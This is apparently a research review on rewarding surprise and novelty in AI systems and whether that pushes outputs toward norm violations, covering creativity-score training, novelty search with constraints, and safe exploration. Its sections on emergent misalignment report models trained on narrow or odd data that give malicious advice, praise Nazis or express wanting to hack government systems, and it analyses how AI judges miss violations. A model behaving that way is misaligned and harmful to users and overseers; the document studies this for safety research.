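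*Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni, 2025) reports a similar split in 600 images. When asked to make images funnier, ChatGPT showed fewer people from stereotyped racial and gender groups, but more people who were old, heavy or visually impaired. An image of an old person isn't offensive in itself, and the audit didn't measure how surprising the images were. But the groups that appeared more often are less politically sensitive, which fits the idea that training makes models careful about some topics but not others.

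Optimizing for funniness may also move a system away from puns, which are surprising but rarely hurt anyone. *HumorGen* (2026) compared jokes written by AI personas based on different theories of humour, and those built on wordplay scored lowest. Other kinds of jokes aren't necessarily offensive, though. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, found that people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes as at least as funny as those of ordinary people. OpenAI had trained that model to avoid offence, so jokes can probably be reasonably funny without being very offensive.

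Whether a joke is offensive also depends on who tells it. In *You Must Be Joking!*, Kant and Norman (2019) argue that benign violation theory needs to consider the teller and the listener separately, along with the social distance between them. Models respond differently depending on who is joking about whom. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's jokes about the poor than for a poor person's jokes about the wealthy. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points.

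If refusals reflect which outputs a model assigns low probability to, a bonus for surprising outputs would favour jokes by the wealthy about the poor more in Claude than in Grok.

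## Training language models to prefer unusual outputs

The joke studies measured what existing models write when someone asks them to be funny. Several research teams instead train models to write less predictable text, usually by scoring responses for creativity and training on the scores. This is close to applying a surprise objective over many training steps, so it could cause drift. The direction of that drift would depend on what the scores reward, which their names don't always describe accurately.

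### What creativity scores reward

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, give each response to a prompt four scores:

- **Surprise:** the response's perplexity under a second language model, Gemma-2-27B. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the surprisal, usually after averaging over tokens, so each extra bit doubles it.
- **Novelty:** how unusual the response's spread of vocabulary is. The software measures the average distance in meaning between the words of the response, subtracts the same average for a set of responses to the prompt, and ignores the sign.
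- **Diversity:** the average distance in meaning between the response and others to the same prompt.
- **Quality:** a rating from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

Perplexity favours extreme surprise much more strongly than surprisal does. Suppose three story endings have surprisals of 1, 6 and 10 bits, which correspond to perplexities of 2, 64 and 1,024. If we rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, the middle ending scores 0.56 on surprisal but only 0.06 on perplexity. With perplexity as the objective, a mildly inventive ending therefore gets a reward near zero when the set also contains a very improbable one, which may well be gibberish.

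The novelty score depends on how different a response's words are from one another, not on whether anyone has had the idea before. A kind ending and a cruel one get the same score if their vocabularies are equally varied, and a response whose words are unusually similar can score as high as one whose words are unusually different. The diversity score is closer to the usual meaning of novelty, which is distance from other items.

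*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight existing creativity tests and sorts their measures into quality, novelty and diversity, with no separate score for surprise. Novelty is how far an answer departs from ordinary ones, and each test measures it differently. In mathematics, a solution counts as novel if it differs from the reference solutions. In one writing test, a text scores higher when fewer of its word sequences also occur in the traceable part of the training text. Across 17 models, novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures.

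Neither set of scores has a separate term for harm or offence. *CreativityPrism* defines quality as fulfilling the task, so a dangerous use for a bottle could count as a good answer to a request for unusual uses. The scores may even discourage breaking task rules. In one coding problem, the model must split a list into pairs without a while loop or a hash map. Both techniques are very common, so breaking the rule is probably the predictable choice, and a reward for novelty should make it less frequent.

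### New wording and good writing

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether new wording is a good sign of creativity. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. The writers made 8,618 judgments of whether an expression made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

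The researchers compared these judgments with n-gram novelty, which is high when an expression's word sequences are rare or absent in a large body of text. They measured it as perplexity, using word counts from the trillions of tokens used to train two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. Each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative (an odds ratio of 1.96). Yet writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be uncreative about 91% of the time. About a quarter of the expressions they judged creative had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for showing a narrator's emotional distance.

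The 91% figure leaves 9% that were judged creative, which is probably above average, since creative expressions were rare throughout the sample and the writers called only 7% of the preselected expressions novel. Most of the other 91% also made sense in context. Only about 8% of all judgments were that an expression didn't fit its context, so even if all of those fell in the top quarter, they would make up at most about a third of it. The rest of the 91% must have been acceptable but unremarkable, and perhaps counted as unusual because nobody had happened to write those words in that order before.

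The risk of nonsense rises with novelty in the models' writing. For each standard deviation increase in log perplexity, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 16% in OLMo's text and 38% in OLMo-2's, with no detectable fall in the human writers' text. People seem better at choosing when to depart from familiar wording, so a score that works tolerably on published fiction may reward errors when used to train a model. These errors are failures of coherence, though, and the study didn't measure harm or offence.

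New wording may not bring new ideas either. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) built a sampler that favours less expected words while excluding very improbable ones. It roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences absent from the training text, but made no detectable difference to the ideas. A reward for unusual phrasing could therefore leave the rate of cruel or dangerous ideas unchanged. AI judges can also score repetition as surprising. This happened in another experiment, where a model often repeated long passages of its own earlier text and the judge could see only a limited stretch of it.

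### Training on the scores

Ismayilzada and colleagues build on direct preference optimization, a standard method that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They multiply each pair's contribution by the preferred response's creativity scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma)\;\ell\,\bigr].$$

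$\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are the scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and each $\lambda$ weights one of them. The term $\ell$ increases as the model favours the preferred response more strongly, and training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$.

Because the scores multiply the preference, they can't reverse it. If human raters preferred an inventive ending to a cruel one, the cruel ending remains the rejected response, however surprising it is. A surprise bonus like the one in the earlier calculation would still reward the cruel ending for being surprising. Multiplying should therefore be safer, provided that raters reject norm-violating outputs.

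The raters judged creativity, and the dataset of more than 200,000 human responses includes answers to tests of malevolent creativity. The higher-rated answer to such a test may be a more ingenious way to hurt someone. If that answer is also surprising, the scores make the model learn more from it.

The method made models' writing more unusual. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the version trained on a given score generally did best on it, with little loss of quality. In a blind comparison of sentence completions, people found the version trained on novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than all four comparison models, including GPT-4o. Models given ordinary preference training on the same pairs also outperformed the existing models, so some of the improvement came from the human data.

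The main experiments didn't include a safety test, but the researchers noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the effect in a language model trained for surprise, and it covers both harm and offence. But they don't report how often this happened or whether the version without creativity scores did the same. The malevolent answers could be the cause, but so could the extra training, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

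A better test could start with the models the researchers have already trained, at weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for each score, with three random seeds. Counting violations at each weight on the surprise score would show whether the outputs drift toward breaking norms. Repeating the training without the malevolent answers would show how much of any drift depends on those answers.

### Other ways to make models less predictable

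Other methods differ in how directly they reward improbable text:

- **Diversity-weighted training.** Chung and colleagues (2025) multiply the preference loss by the diversity score alone, which is the same as setting the other three weights to zero. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe the result as more diverse writing with minimal effect on quality.
- **Choosing unusual pairs.** *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a diversity measure to choose which responses to prefer, subject to a quality threshold. When the measure was the model's own probability, the trained model used 35.1% more distinct words than Llama 3.1 8B, at a higher quality score.
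- **Curiosity during training.** *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus based on prediction errors to the ordinary reward for pleasing people. The bonus applies only where the probability of the chosen token indicates enough novelty, and a KL penalty still limits how far the model moves.
- **Imitating less polished models.** Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, train a model to mark passages where it should write more like a base model, one without further training to be helpful. People rated its stories as more creative than those of the ordinary trained model in 70.3% of cases.

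These gains are in variety, quality and creativity, so they don't show whether norm violations became more common. The last method especially needs checking, because a model that returns to a base model's style might regain some of that model's norm violations along with its variety.

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is meant to counteract typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text, which makes trained models repetitive. The method becomes a surprise objective only if the user deliberately favours the improbable responses.

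The gains from verbalized sampling may also be small. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original version with asking for all the answers to a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers each, verbalized sampling covered 89% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 78% with GPT-4o, while asking for all the answers covered about 92% and 93%.

Safety testers also use novelty bonuses, but they pair them with an explicit reward for harmful output. Their results therefore show that the bonuses help find a wider range of failures, not that rewarding novelty alone makes outputs drift toward norm violations.

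### Harmless but strange training data

Training for surprise could also lead to norm violations indirectly. A model that learns to write odd but harmless things might come to behave like the sort of person who writes them, even on unrelated subjects.

The concern comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In the first well-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code without warning the user, and then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in reply to unrelated questions.

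Later experiments trained models on harmless but unusual examples instead of the bad behaviour. They did not reward surprise, so they test only the second half of the indirect route. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) used answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other subjects. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) used 200 correct answers that mentioned excrement, such as "Dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement.

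In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on a smaller open model. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes training on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers rewritten with swear words.

| Training data | Model | Control | Harmful answers |
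|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4.1 | Popular tastes, expressed equally strongly | 15.9%, "notably lower" in the control |
| Unpopular tastes | Llama 3.1 8B | None reported | 5.9% of coherent answers |
| Mentions of excrement | GPT-4.1-nano | Ordinary answers to the same questions | Rare, but more common than in the control |
| Mentions of excrement | Llama 3.1 8B | None reported | 4.5% of coherent answers |
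| Swearing | Llama 3.1 8B | The original answers, without swearing | 10 of the 75 worst-rated answers, none in the control |

Some of the harmful answers were serious, including ones from Bostock's model that expressed a desire to hack into government systems or encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products. But the rates of harmful answers are hard to compare. A commenter on Bostock's post noted that harmless training data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on the same questions, so the figures without controls may overstate the effect of strangeness. Gupta and colleagues also found that changing the AI judge raised the rate for unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0% on the same answers.

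The judge can rate an answer as harmful when it is only strange or offensive. In the swearing experiment, it gave only 10 points out of 100 to a harmless, foul-mouthed account of the Svalbard seed vault. The experimenter told the judge to ignore bad language and reread the 75 lowest-rated answers, most of which were not malicious. The model had mainly learned to talk like someone who swears a lot. Some answers were nasty in the way a rude person can be, but they rarely resembled the cartoonish evil of the insecure-code experiments.

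### Strangeness or implied character

Woodruff attributes the effect to the tastes' unpopularity, because the popular tastes had much less effect. But the unpopular tastes weren't a random sample. Woodruff selected them for the dataset after noticing that misaligned models tended to express such preferences. Some rare tastes, such as a love of medieval lute music, would strike few people as a sign of malice. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect came from the tastes being rare or from their suggesting bad character.

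Bostock's experiment has a related problem. Before training, the loss (average surprisal per token) was about 6 natural units for the answers about excrement and 3 for the ordinary ones, or typical token probabilities of about 0.25% and 5%. Training reduced both losses to about 1, so the answers about excrement required a larger change in the model, and the size of that change could explain some of the harm.

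A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, suggests that surprisal is not the whole explanation. It used answers rewritten in a mystical style, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The starting loss was slightly higher, at about 7, but the trained model gave fewer harmful answers and none about hacking or cleaning products. A commenter objected that the model had probably learned the mystical style and ignored the excrement. Even if that is right, the result suggests that some strange styles are less dangerous to learn than others.

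Another commenter on Bostock's post proposes that training works like an update to the model's beliefs about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with 99% confidence that the speaker is an ordinary assistant and 1% that it is a provocateur. If a provocateur is 20 times as likely to give a certain odd answer, training on one example of that answer raises the probability of a provocateur to about 17%, and a second example raises it to 80%. An answer that is just as improbable, but that both characters are equally likely to give, leaves the probabilities unchanged. On this account, the effect of training depends on something closer to Bayesian surprise than to surprisal, so strange text leads to harm only when it points to a harmful character.

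Work on strange generalization from narrow training fits that account. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to respond to numbers with place names such as "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The data contained no nationalist text, yet the model began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted. The study also includes a model trained on ordinary instructions with no planted behaviour, but it reports no rate of harmful answers for either model that would isolate the effect of the names. The names' historical associations seem to explain the result better than their rarity does, since random pairs of numbers and places would be just as hard to predict.

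Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, produced a similar change in Llama 3.3 70B without any training. They put harmless facts about Hitler's life in the prompt, and after five to ten of them the model began to identify as Hitler. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. This suggests that the identity implied by the facts caused the change, because no single fact was harmful or particularly strange. But prompting failed to reproduce the effect with the German place names, so this result may not explain every case that involves training.

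Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question the explanation based on character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They changed the format of three datasets while keeping their content. For example, they presented a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos as the output of a short computer program. The change reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets. If the content alone implied a bad character, the format should have mattered much less. They also found that models trained on openly harmful data behaved worst on questions similar to that data, while models told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

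Strangeness alone doesn't explain this result well either, since a program that returns a musical preference is at least as strange as a person who states one. The simplest reading is that bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples, and that the character those examples imply affects what kind of behaviour spreads.

How far a trained behavior spreads to other subjects may be predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe or flattering advice. For each pair of subjects, they could use much the same formula across models to estimate the rate of bad answers in one subject from the rate in the other. Updating only a model's last few layers reduced how far unsafe advice spread for a given amount of learning. Because the training data was already bad, these results can't show whether harmless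 oddities spread the same way.

A reward for surprise would probably produce more varied outputs than the ones used in these experiments. A mixture of puns, mystical remarks and obscure tastes doesn't suggest a particular kind of speaker in the way that two hundred jokes about excrement suggest a crude one. The indirect route therefore seems most likely when the reward keeps favouring one disreputable style, which can happen if the reward is surprisal under a fixed base distribution.

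## Minimum standards and human judgement as limits on novelty

Novelty search doesn't penalize violations, so designers who want to exclude them have to add a rule. The simplest rule is a minimum standard. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, in which a candidate that falls below the standard gets a novelty score of zero and can't reproduce. Candidates that meet the standard compete on novelty alone. In mazes with missing outer walls, this method worked better than ordinary novelty search.

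The method has two known difficulties. First, if no candidate in the initial population qualifies, they all score zero and the search is random until one qualifies. Lehman and Stanley suggest starting with at least one candidate that meets the standard. Second, if the standard is strict, most small changes to a qualifying candidate produce a failing one, so the search spends its time testing candidates that can't reproduce. The search may also get stuck in one acceptable region because the only route to another passes through unacceptable designs.

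### Playable and unplayable maps

In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius measured these effects on maps for strategy games. A map is a grid of open tiles, walls, bases and resources. It is playable only if open paths connect every base to all the other bases and resources. An unplayable map breaks the task's rules but harms nobody. Novelty depends on the share of tiles that differ between two maps.

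They ran each method 50 times, with 100 maps per generation. About 3% of random small maps are playable, but only about 10 in a million random large ones are. These results come from runs that made new maps mainly by combining two parents:

| Method | Playable small maps at the end, out of 100 | Average difference between playable small maps | Runs that found a playable large map |
|---|---|---|---|
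| Novelty search | 14.7 | 52% of tiles | 34 of 50 |
| With a minimum standard | 96.7 | 40% of tiles | 7 of 50 |
| Feasible-infeasible search | 51.6 | 47% of tiles | 50 of 50 |

The minimum standard made the playable small maps less varied, and on large maps it usually left the search with no maps to breed from. Both problems were much smaller when the software made each new map by randomly changing a single parent. Every method then found a playable large map in all 50 runs, and the average difference between small maps was 58% with the standard and 60% without it.

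However, a standard for reproduction doesn't prevent violations. In the single-parent runs on large maps, only about 32 of the final 100 maps were playable, even though unplayable maps could no longer reproduce once the search had found a playable one. Such violations don't matter for maps on a computer, but a robot that tests its movements on real people would do any damage before the standard could reject the movement.

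In these runs, when ordinary novelty search started from random small maps and changed one parent at a time, the unplayable share fell from about 97% to 89%. When it started from maps with no walls, all of them playable, the share rose from zero to about 88%. The starting point therefore determined the direction of drift but had little effect on the final share. We can't attribute the rise to selection for novelty, because random changes add walls to an open map however the software chooses parents. Liapis and colleagues report no version that chose parents at random, so we can't separate the two effects.

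### A second population for rule-breakers

Feasible-infeasible novelty search keeps rule-breaking candidates but stops them from competing with the others. It puts playable maps in one population, where it selects for novelty, and unplayable maps in another, where it selects those closest to being playable. Offspring go to the population that matches their own playability, even if their parents were in the other one.

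The second population needs a measure of how badly a map breaks the rule. For a map with $B$ bases and $R$ resources, Liapis and colleagues use

$$f = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{RB},$$

where $u_b$ counts the missing connections between bases and $u_r$ counts those between bases and resources. Suppose a map has two connected bases and four resources, one of which neither base can reach. Two of the eight base-to-resource connections are missing, so the score is 0.25. A map with two unreachable resources scores 0.5, so it is less likely to reproduce.

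With this guidance, the method found a playable large map in every run, after 8.5 generations on average. The search with a minimum standard took 43 generations on average in its seven successful runs. Liapis and colleagues also guaranteed the playable population at least half of all offspring. Without that guarantee, the playable population in single-parent runs on large maps ended with about 3 maps instead of 16.

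Another version selects for novelty in both populations. It produced the most varied playable maps of any method when combining parents to make medium-sized maps. But it also deliberately builds a varied collection of violations, which would be a poor idea if those violations were harmful, such as recipes for poison.

The approach also works with other measures of what is unexpected. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) evolved pictures of spaceships while a neural network repeatedly relearned which visual differences counted as new. The rules stayed fixed, so every ship had to be in one piece and fill at least half the picture's height and width. In *Constrained Surprise Search for Content Generation*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis rewarded unexpected uses of weapons in a shooting game while requiring each pair of weapons to be balanced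 and effective. Missing connections and loose pixels are easy to count, but it's hard to measure how far a story is from being acceptable to a child, so a similar search for stories would need a human or automated judge.

### Houses that a simulated person can live in

A smaller archive isn't necessarily worse. In *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI*, Charity, Rajesh and colleagues (2020) evolved furnished one-room houses for a simulated person who dies if hunger or energy reaches zero. Each house scores between 0 and 1 for how well it meets six needs, or 0 if the occupant dies.

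| Minimum score required | Novel houses found | Average score of the final population | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.139 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 0.162 | 0.57 |

Without a standard, novelty search found nearly three times as many novel houses, and its best house was about as good. But its final population scored 0.033 on average, so at least two-thirds of those houses would have failed the lower standard of 0.1, probably because most of them killed the occupant.

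The averages describe the population at the end of a run, not the archive of novel houses, and Charity and colleagues don't report how many of the 181 houses in the unrestricted search's archive were liveable. If about a third were, that search found as many liveable houses as the stricter standard did, even if all 62 houses found under the stricter standard were liveable. The stricter standard could therefore have greatly reduced the number of liveable novel houses, left it unchanged or increased it.

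A house can also meet the minimum standard in a way the standard's designer didn't intend. In a separate search that rewarded only the score, half the final houses had a coffee maker instead of a bed, because coffee restored more energy and also relieved hunger. That search had no novelty reward, so the flaw was in the score. But these houses without beds would still meet a minimum standard based on the same score.

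### Raising the standard gradually

Progressive minimal criteria novelty search avoids an empty start by setting the standard so low that every candidate qualifies, then raising it. Gomes and colleagues update the standard $m$ in each generation $g$ by

$$m_g = m_{g-1} + S\,\max(0,\; v_g - m_{g-1}),$$

where $v_g$ is the population's median performance and $S$ controls how fast the standard rises. They set $S$ to 0.25. If the standard starts at 0 and the median is 0.4, the standard rises to 0.1. If the median stays at 0.4, the standard rises to 0.175 in the next generation. It never falls.

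They tested this on the robot swarms that share a charging station. When the description of behaviour included the robots' movement and distance from the charger, ordinary novelty search mostly explored behaviours in which at most one robot survived. It could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance while the robots ran out of power. With the progressive standard, the search spent more time on swarms with many survivors and still found the same broad range of behaviours.

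Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, evolved predators and prey together in a simulated chase and scored how evenly each search covered the possible behaviours. A related minimum standard, which excluded candidates below the current median in each generation, reduced coverage from 0.64 to 0.59 for predators and from 0.60 to 0.53 for prey. But coverage of effective predator behaviours rose from 0.62 to 0.70, so the variety predators lost was mostly among ineffective strategies.

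All these standards measure performance, so a robot swarm whose members ram each other off the charger would pass if enough of them survived. A performance standard can also exclude useful intermediate steps. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) reports an earlier comparison in which the progressive method did not work well on problems where the route to a good solution leads through poor ones, while adding novelty and performance together worked well.

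### Competing only with similar candidates

Quality-diversity search usually judges a candidate's performance against that of similar candidates. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of novelty search that rewards candidates for differing from others and for outperforming their nearest neighbours. A slow crawling robot then competes with other crawlers rather than with the fastest runner. MAP-Elites similarly keeps the best candidate in each cell of its grid.

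Local competition protects unusual designs but does little to prevent violations. If every candidate in a region breaks a rule, the best of them still survives, and further competition favors candidates that score even higher. For example, a search for stories with one cell for cruel endings would keep the most effective cruel ending. Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues also describe constrained MAP-Elites, which adds a rule by keeping permitted and rule-breaking candidates in separate populations within each cell.

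### Penalties that novelty can outbid

Designers can also subtract points for a violation or, equivalently, add points for good behaviour. Gomes and colleagues tested a weighted sum that gave novelty 75% of the score and performance 25%, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the current population. A swarm that is the most novel but performs worst therefore scores 0.75, while one that performs best but is the least novel scores 0.25. In practice the weighted sum worked well. Like the progressive standard, it shifted the search towards swarms that survived, making poor swarms less common without ruling out any particular one.

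Surprisal makes this weakness worse because it has no fixed upper limit. If each bit of surprisal adds one point and a violation subtracts ten, a violating output with 11 more bits than an acceptable one still scores one point higher.

The earlier calculation for rare violations shows how this affects a whole distribution. Suppose a violation penalty subtracts 2 points from the score, in units where the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The violation penalty divides the odds of a violation by about 7.4, whatever the weight on surprise. With a surprise weight of $L = 0.5$, the share of violations among coherent outputs falls from 9.5% to 1.4%. At $L = 2$, it falls from 49% to about 12%. A designer who tuned the violation penalty at the lower weight would see violations return as the weight increased. A hard limit would keep the share at zero for every $L$ if it detected every violation.

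Liapis and colleagues point out another difficulty specific to novelty search. A candidate's score depends on its distance from its neighbours, so it is unclear whether a penalty should reduce only the violating candidate's score or also the credit an acceptable candidate gets for differing from a violation. Keeping acceptable and violating candidates in separate populations avoids this problem.

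### Judges of what is interesting

Many standards are too hard to write as a formula, so some researchers use a language model to judge instead. In *OMNI*, a language model is given the tasks an agent has mastered and predicts which others a person would find interesting to learn next. The software chooses practice tasks according to how fast the agent is improving at them, but multiplies the weight of any task predicted to be boring by 0.001.

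One test used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. If the agent were improving equally fast at all 105, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the judge and 0.6% with it. In the experiment, the agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks with the judge and 9 without it. The factor of 0.001 reduces practice on boring tasks but doesn't eliminate it, so a thousand of them would together get as much practice as one interesting task.

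*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to invent tasks and write the code for them. In a second judgement of interest, the system compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Removing the judgements of interest made the tasks significantly less diverse, so this kind of limit can increase variety. The full system also scored higher on a measure of progress, but that measure counts only tasks that a language model rates as interesting, which favours a system built to meet that standard.

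An output can be interesting without being acceptable. False news spreads partly because it is startling, and a judge that has learned human tastes might prefer some norm-violating outputs. A designer could also tell the judge to reject violations, but a similar instruction to joke-writing models removed only some of the offensive content.

Faldor and colleagues note that earlier quality-diversity systems, including Bradley and colleagues' (which uses AI feedback) and Ding and colleagues' (which uses human feedback), often use a fixed archive with hand-picked categories. This limits what they can discover, but it also lets designers leave out categories they don't want filled.

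### Violations that the judge misses

Suppose an archive has room for 1,000 distinct acceptable designs, and the search finds all of them early on. It then keeps looking for anything unfamiliar and tries 20 new violations per round. The judge catches 19 of them, and one gets into the archive. After 500 rounds, the archive contains 1,000 acceptable designs and 500 violations, so a third of it breaks the rules even though the judge caught 95% of the violations.

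This happens because the archive rejects repeats of acceptable designs but keeps every new violation that the judge misses. These violations can also produce offspring. If the judge consistently misses one kind, the offspring will probably get past it too, and the search will explore that kind in detail.

The outcome is worse if judges make more mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. If the judge missed 20% of these violations, four would enter the archive each round, and after 500 rounds two-thirds of the archive would break the rules. Random network distillation gives some reason to expect more mistakes, because it steers a search towards inputs on which one neural network makes large errors, and similar networks may be unreliable on those inputs too. A large language model is trained on far more data than the small network in that method, so the effect on its judgements may be weaker.

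A direct test would report the judge's error rate separately for familiar and unfamiliar outputs. Faldor and colleagues give one overall figure, 72.7% agreement between 50 people and their automatic check of whether a robot had completed its task. They suggest that a model's judgements of what is interesting could extend well beyond human data, but leave the question for future work. The judge in *OMNI* did almost as well as a perfect one, and it still helped when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. But this was a mild test, because the tasks were variations on 15 familiar ones.

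Judges also wrongly penalize harmless answers. In the swearing experiment, an AI judge gave one a very low rating because of its language. A judge that mistakes strangeness for harm will reject acceptable novel outputs and may still accept a politely worded violation.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. One that also missed 5% of violations, independently of the first, would leave 25 of the 500 in the archive, while one that missed the same violations as the first would leave all 500. People could also check random samples of the archive. When a third of the entries are violations, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one, so occasional checks by people who recognize violations would probably reveal the problem long before round 500.

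## Keeping exploring agents close to trusted behaviour

Rejecting a violation after it happens is too late for a robot working among people, so rules for exploring agents must affect what the agent tries as well as which results it keeps.

### A limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning counts harm separately from reward, as a cost. A designer might set a cost of 1 for each collision and a limit $d$ on the expected total per episode. With a curiosity bonus of weight $w$, the agent's problem is

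$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + w\,J_b(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$, $J_b$ and $J_c$ are the task reward, bonus and cost that the policy $\pi$ can expect to collect.

The usual way to solve this turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The agent maximizes $J_r + wJ_b - \lambda(J_c - d)$, while the training software repeatedly updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\},$$

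with $\eta$ setting the size of each step. Suppose the limit is 2 collisions per episode, the agent averages 6 and $\eta$ is 0.05. The weight then rises by 0.2 at each update until collisions cost the agent more than they bring in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, so that the agent can weigh the two.

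Adjusting the weight solves a problem with fixed penalties, which can become too small when the surprise bonus grows. In the earlier example, keeping rare violations to 2% of coherent outputs requires a penalty of about 1.6 points at $L = 0.5$ and 3.9 points at $L = 2$. A designer who set a 2% limit wouldn't have to work out either penalty.

The update rule matters, though. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises the weight by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 after any other. These steps cancel out when half the episodes violate the constraint, so the rule puts no lasting pressure on an agent that violates it in 40% of episodes.

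Even an optimal solution under a limit $d$ on average cost allows some harm. If violations increase the agent's surprise reward, it will use its whole allowance, so the limit stops drift at $d$ rather than zero. An average of 2 collisions per episode could also mean 200 collisions in one episode out of every hundred and none in the rest. The limit also covers only the kinds of harm included in the cost.

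Averaging over training causes a similar problem. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) studies agents that try to spread their visits as evenly as possible over situations and actions, subject to a limit. Wolf and colleagues object that earlier guarantees let caution at one point in training offset violations at another. If half the policies produced in training score 4 on the limited quantity and the rest score 0, they meet a limit of 2 on average, but the designer might deploy one that scores 4. Wolf and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of any excess over the limit, and prove that the final policy itself comes close to satisfying the limit.

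### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent can have accidents during training even if its final policy is guaranteed to be safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many constrained methods ensure safety only once training has converged. To measure violations during training, the set of benchmark tasks *CRAX* (2026) includes a cumulative violation score, the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. A score of 0.5 means that the agent's cost exceeded the limit by half on average during training.

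To explore safely, an agent has to predict how unsafe an action would be before trying it. *ActSafe* handles this with a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent gets an intrinsic reward for going where the model is most uncertain, but it may use only policies that stay within the safety limit even in the worst version of the environment that fits the data. It starts with policies already known to be safe, and more policies qualify as the model's uncertainty shrinks.

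In tests with a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, this agent incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. But a version of *ActSafe* that applied the limit to the model's best guess, instead of the worst case, did incur costs. A cost limit therefore isn't enough to keep a curious agent safe if its predictions are wrong in the places it explores. The agent's caution also lowered its final reward.

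On harder tasks, where the agent had to navigate by camera, the researchers didn't count violations during the first 200,000 steps. After that, *ActSafe* violated the limits much less than the comparison methods. On three tasks with rare rewards, it also did much better than an agent with no intrinsic reward, and exceeded the limit only once. Because the early violations weren't counted, an agent learning on a real road would need to get its first 200,000 steps from somewhere safe.

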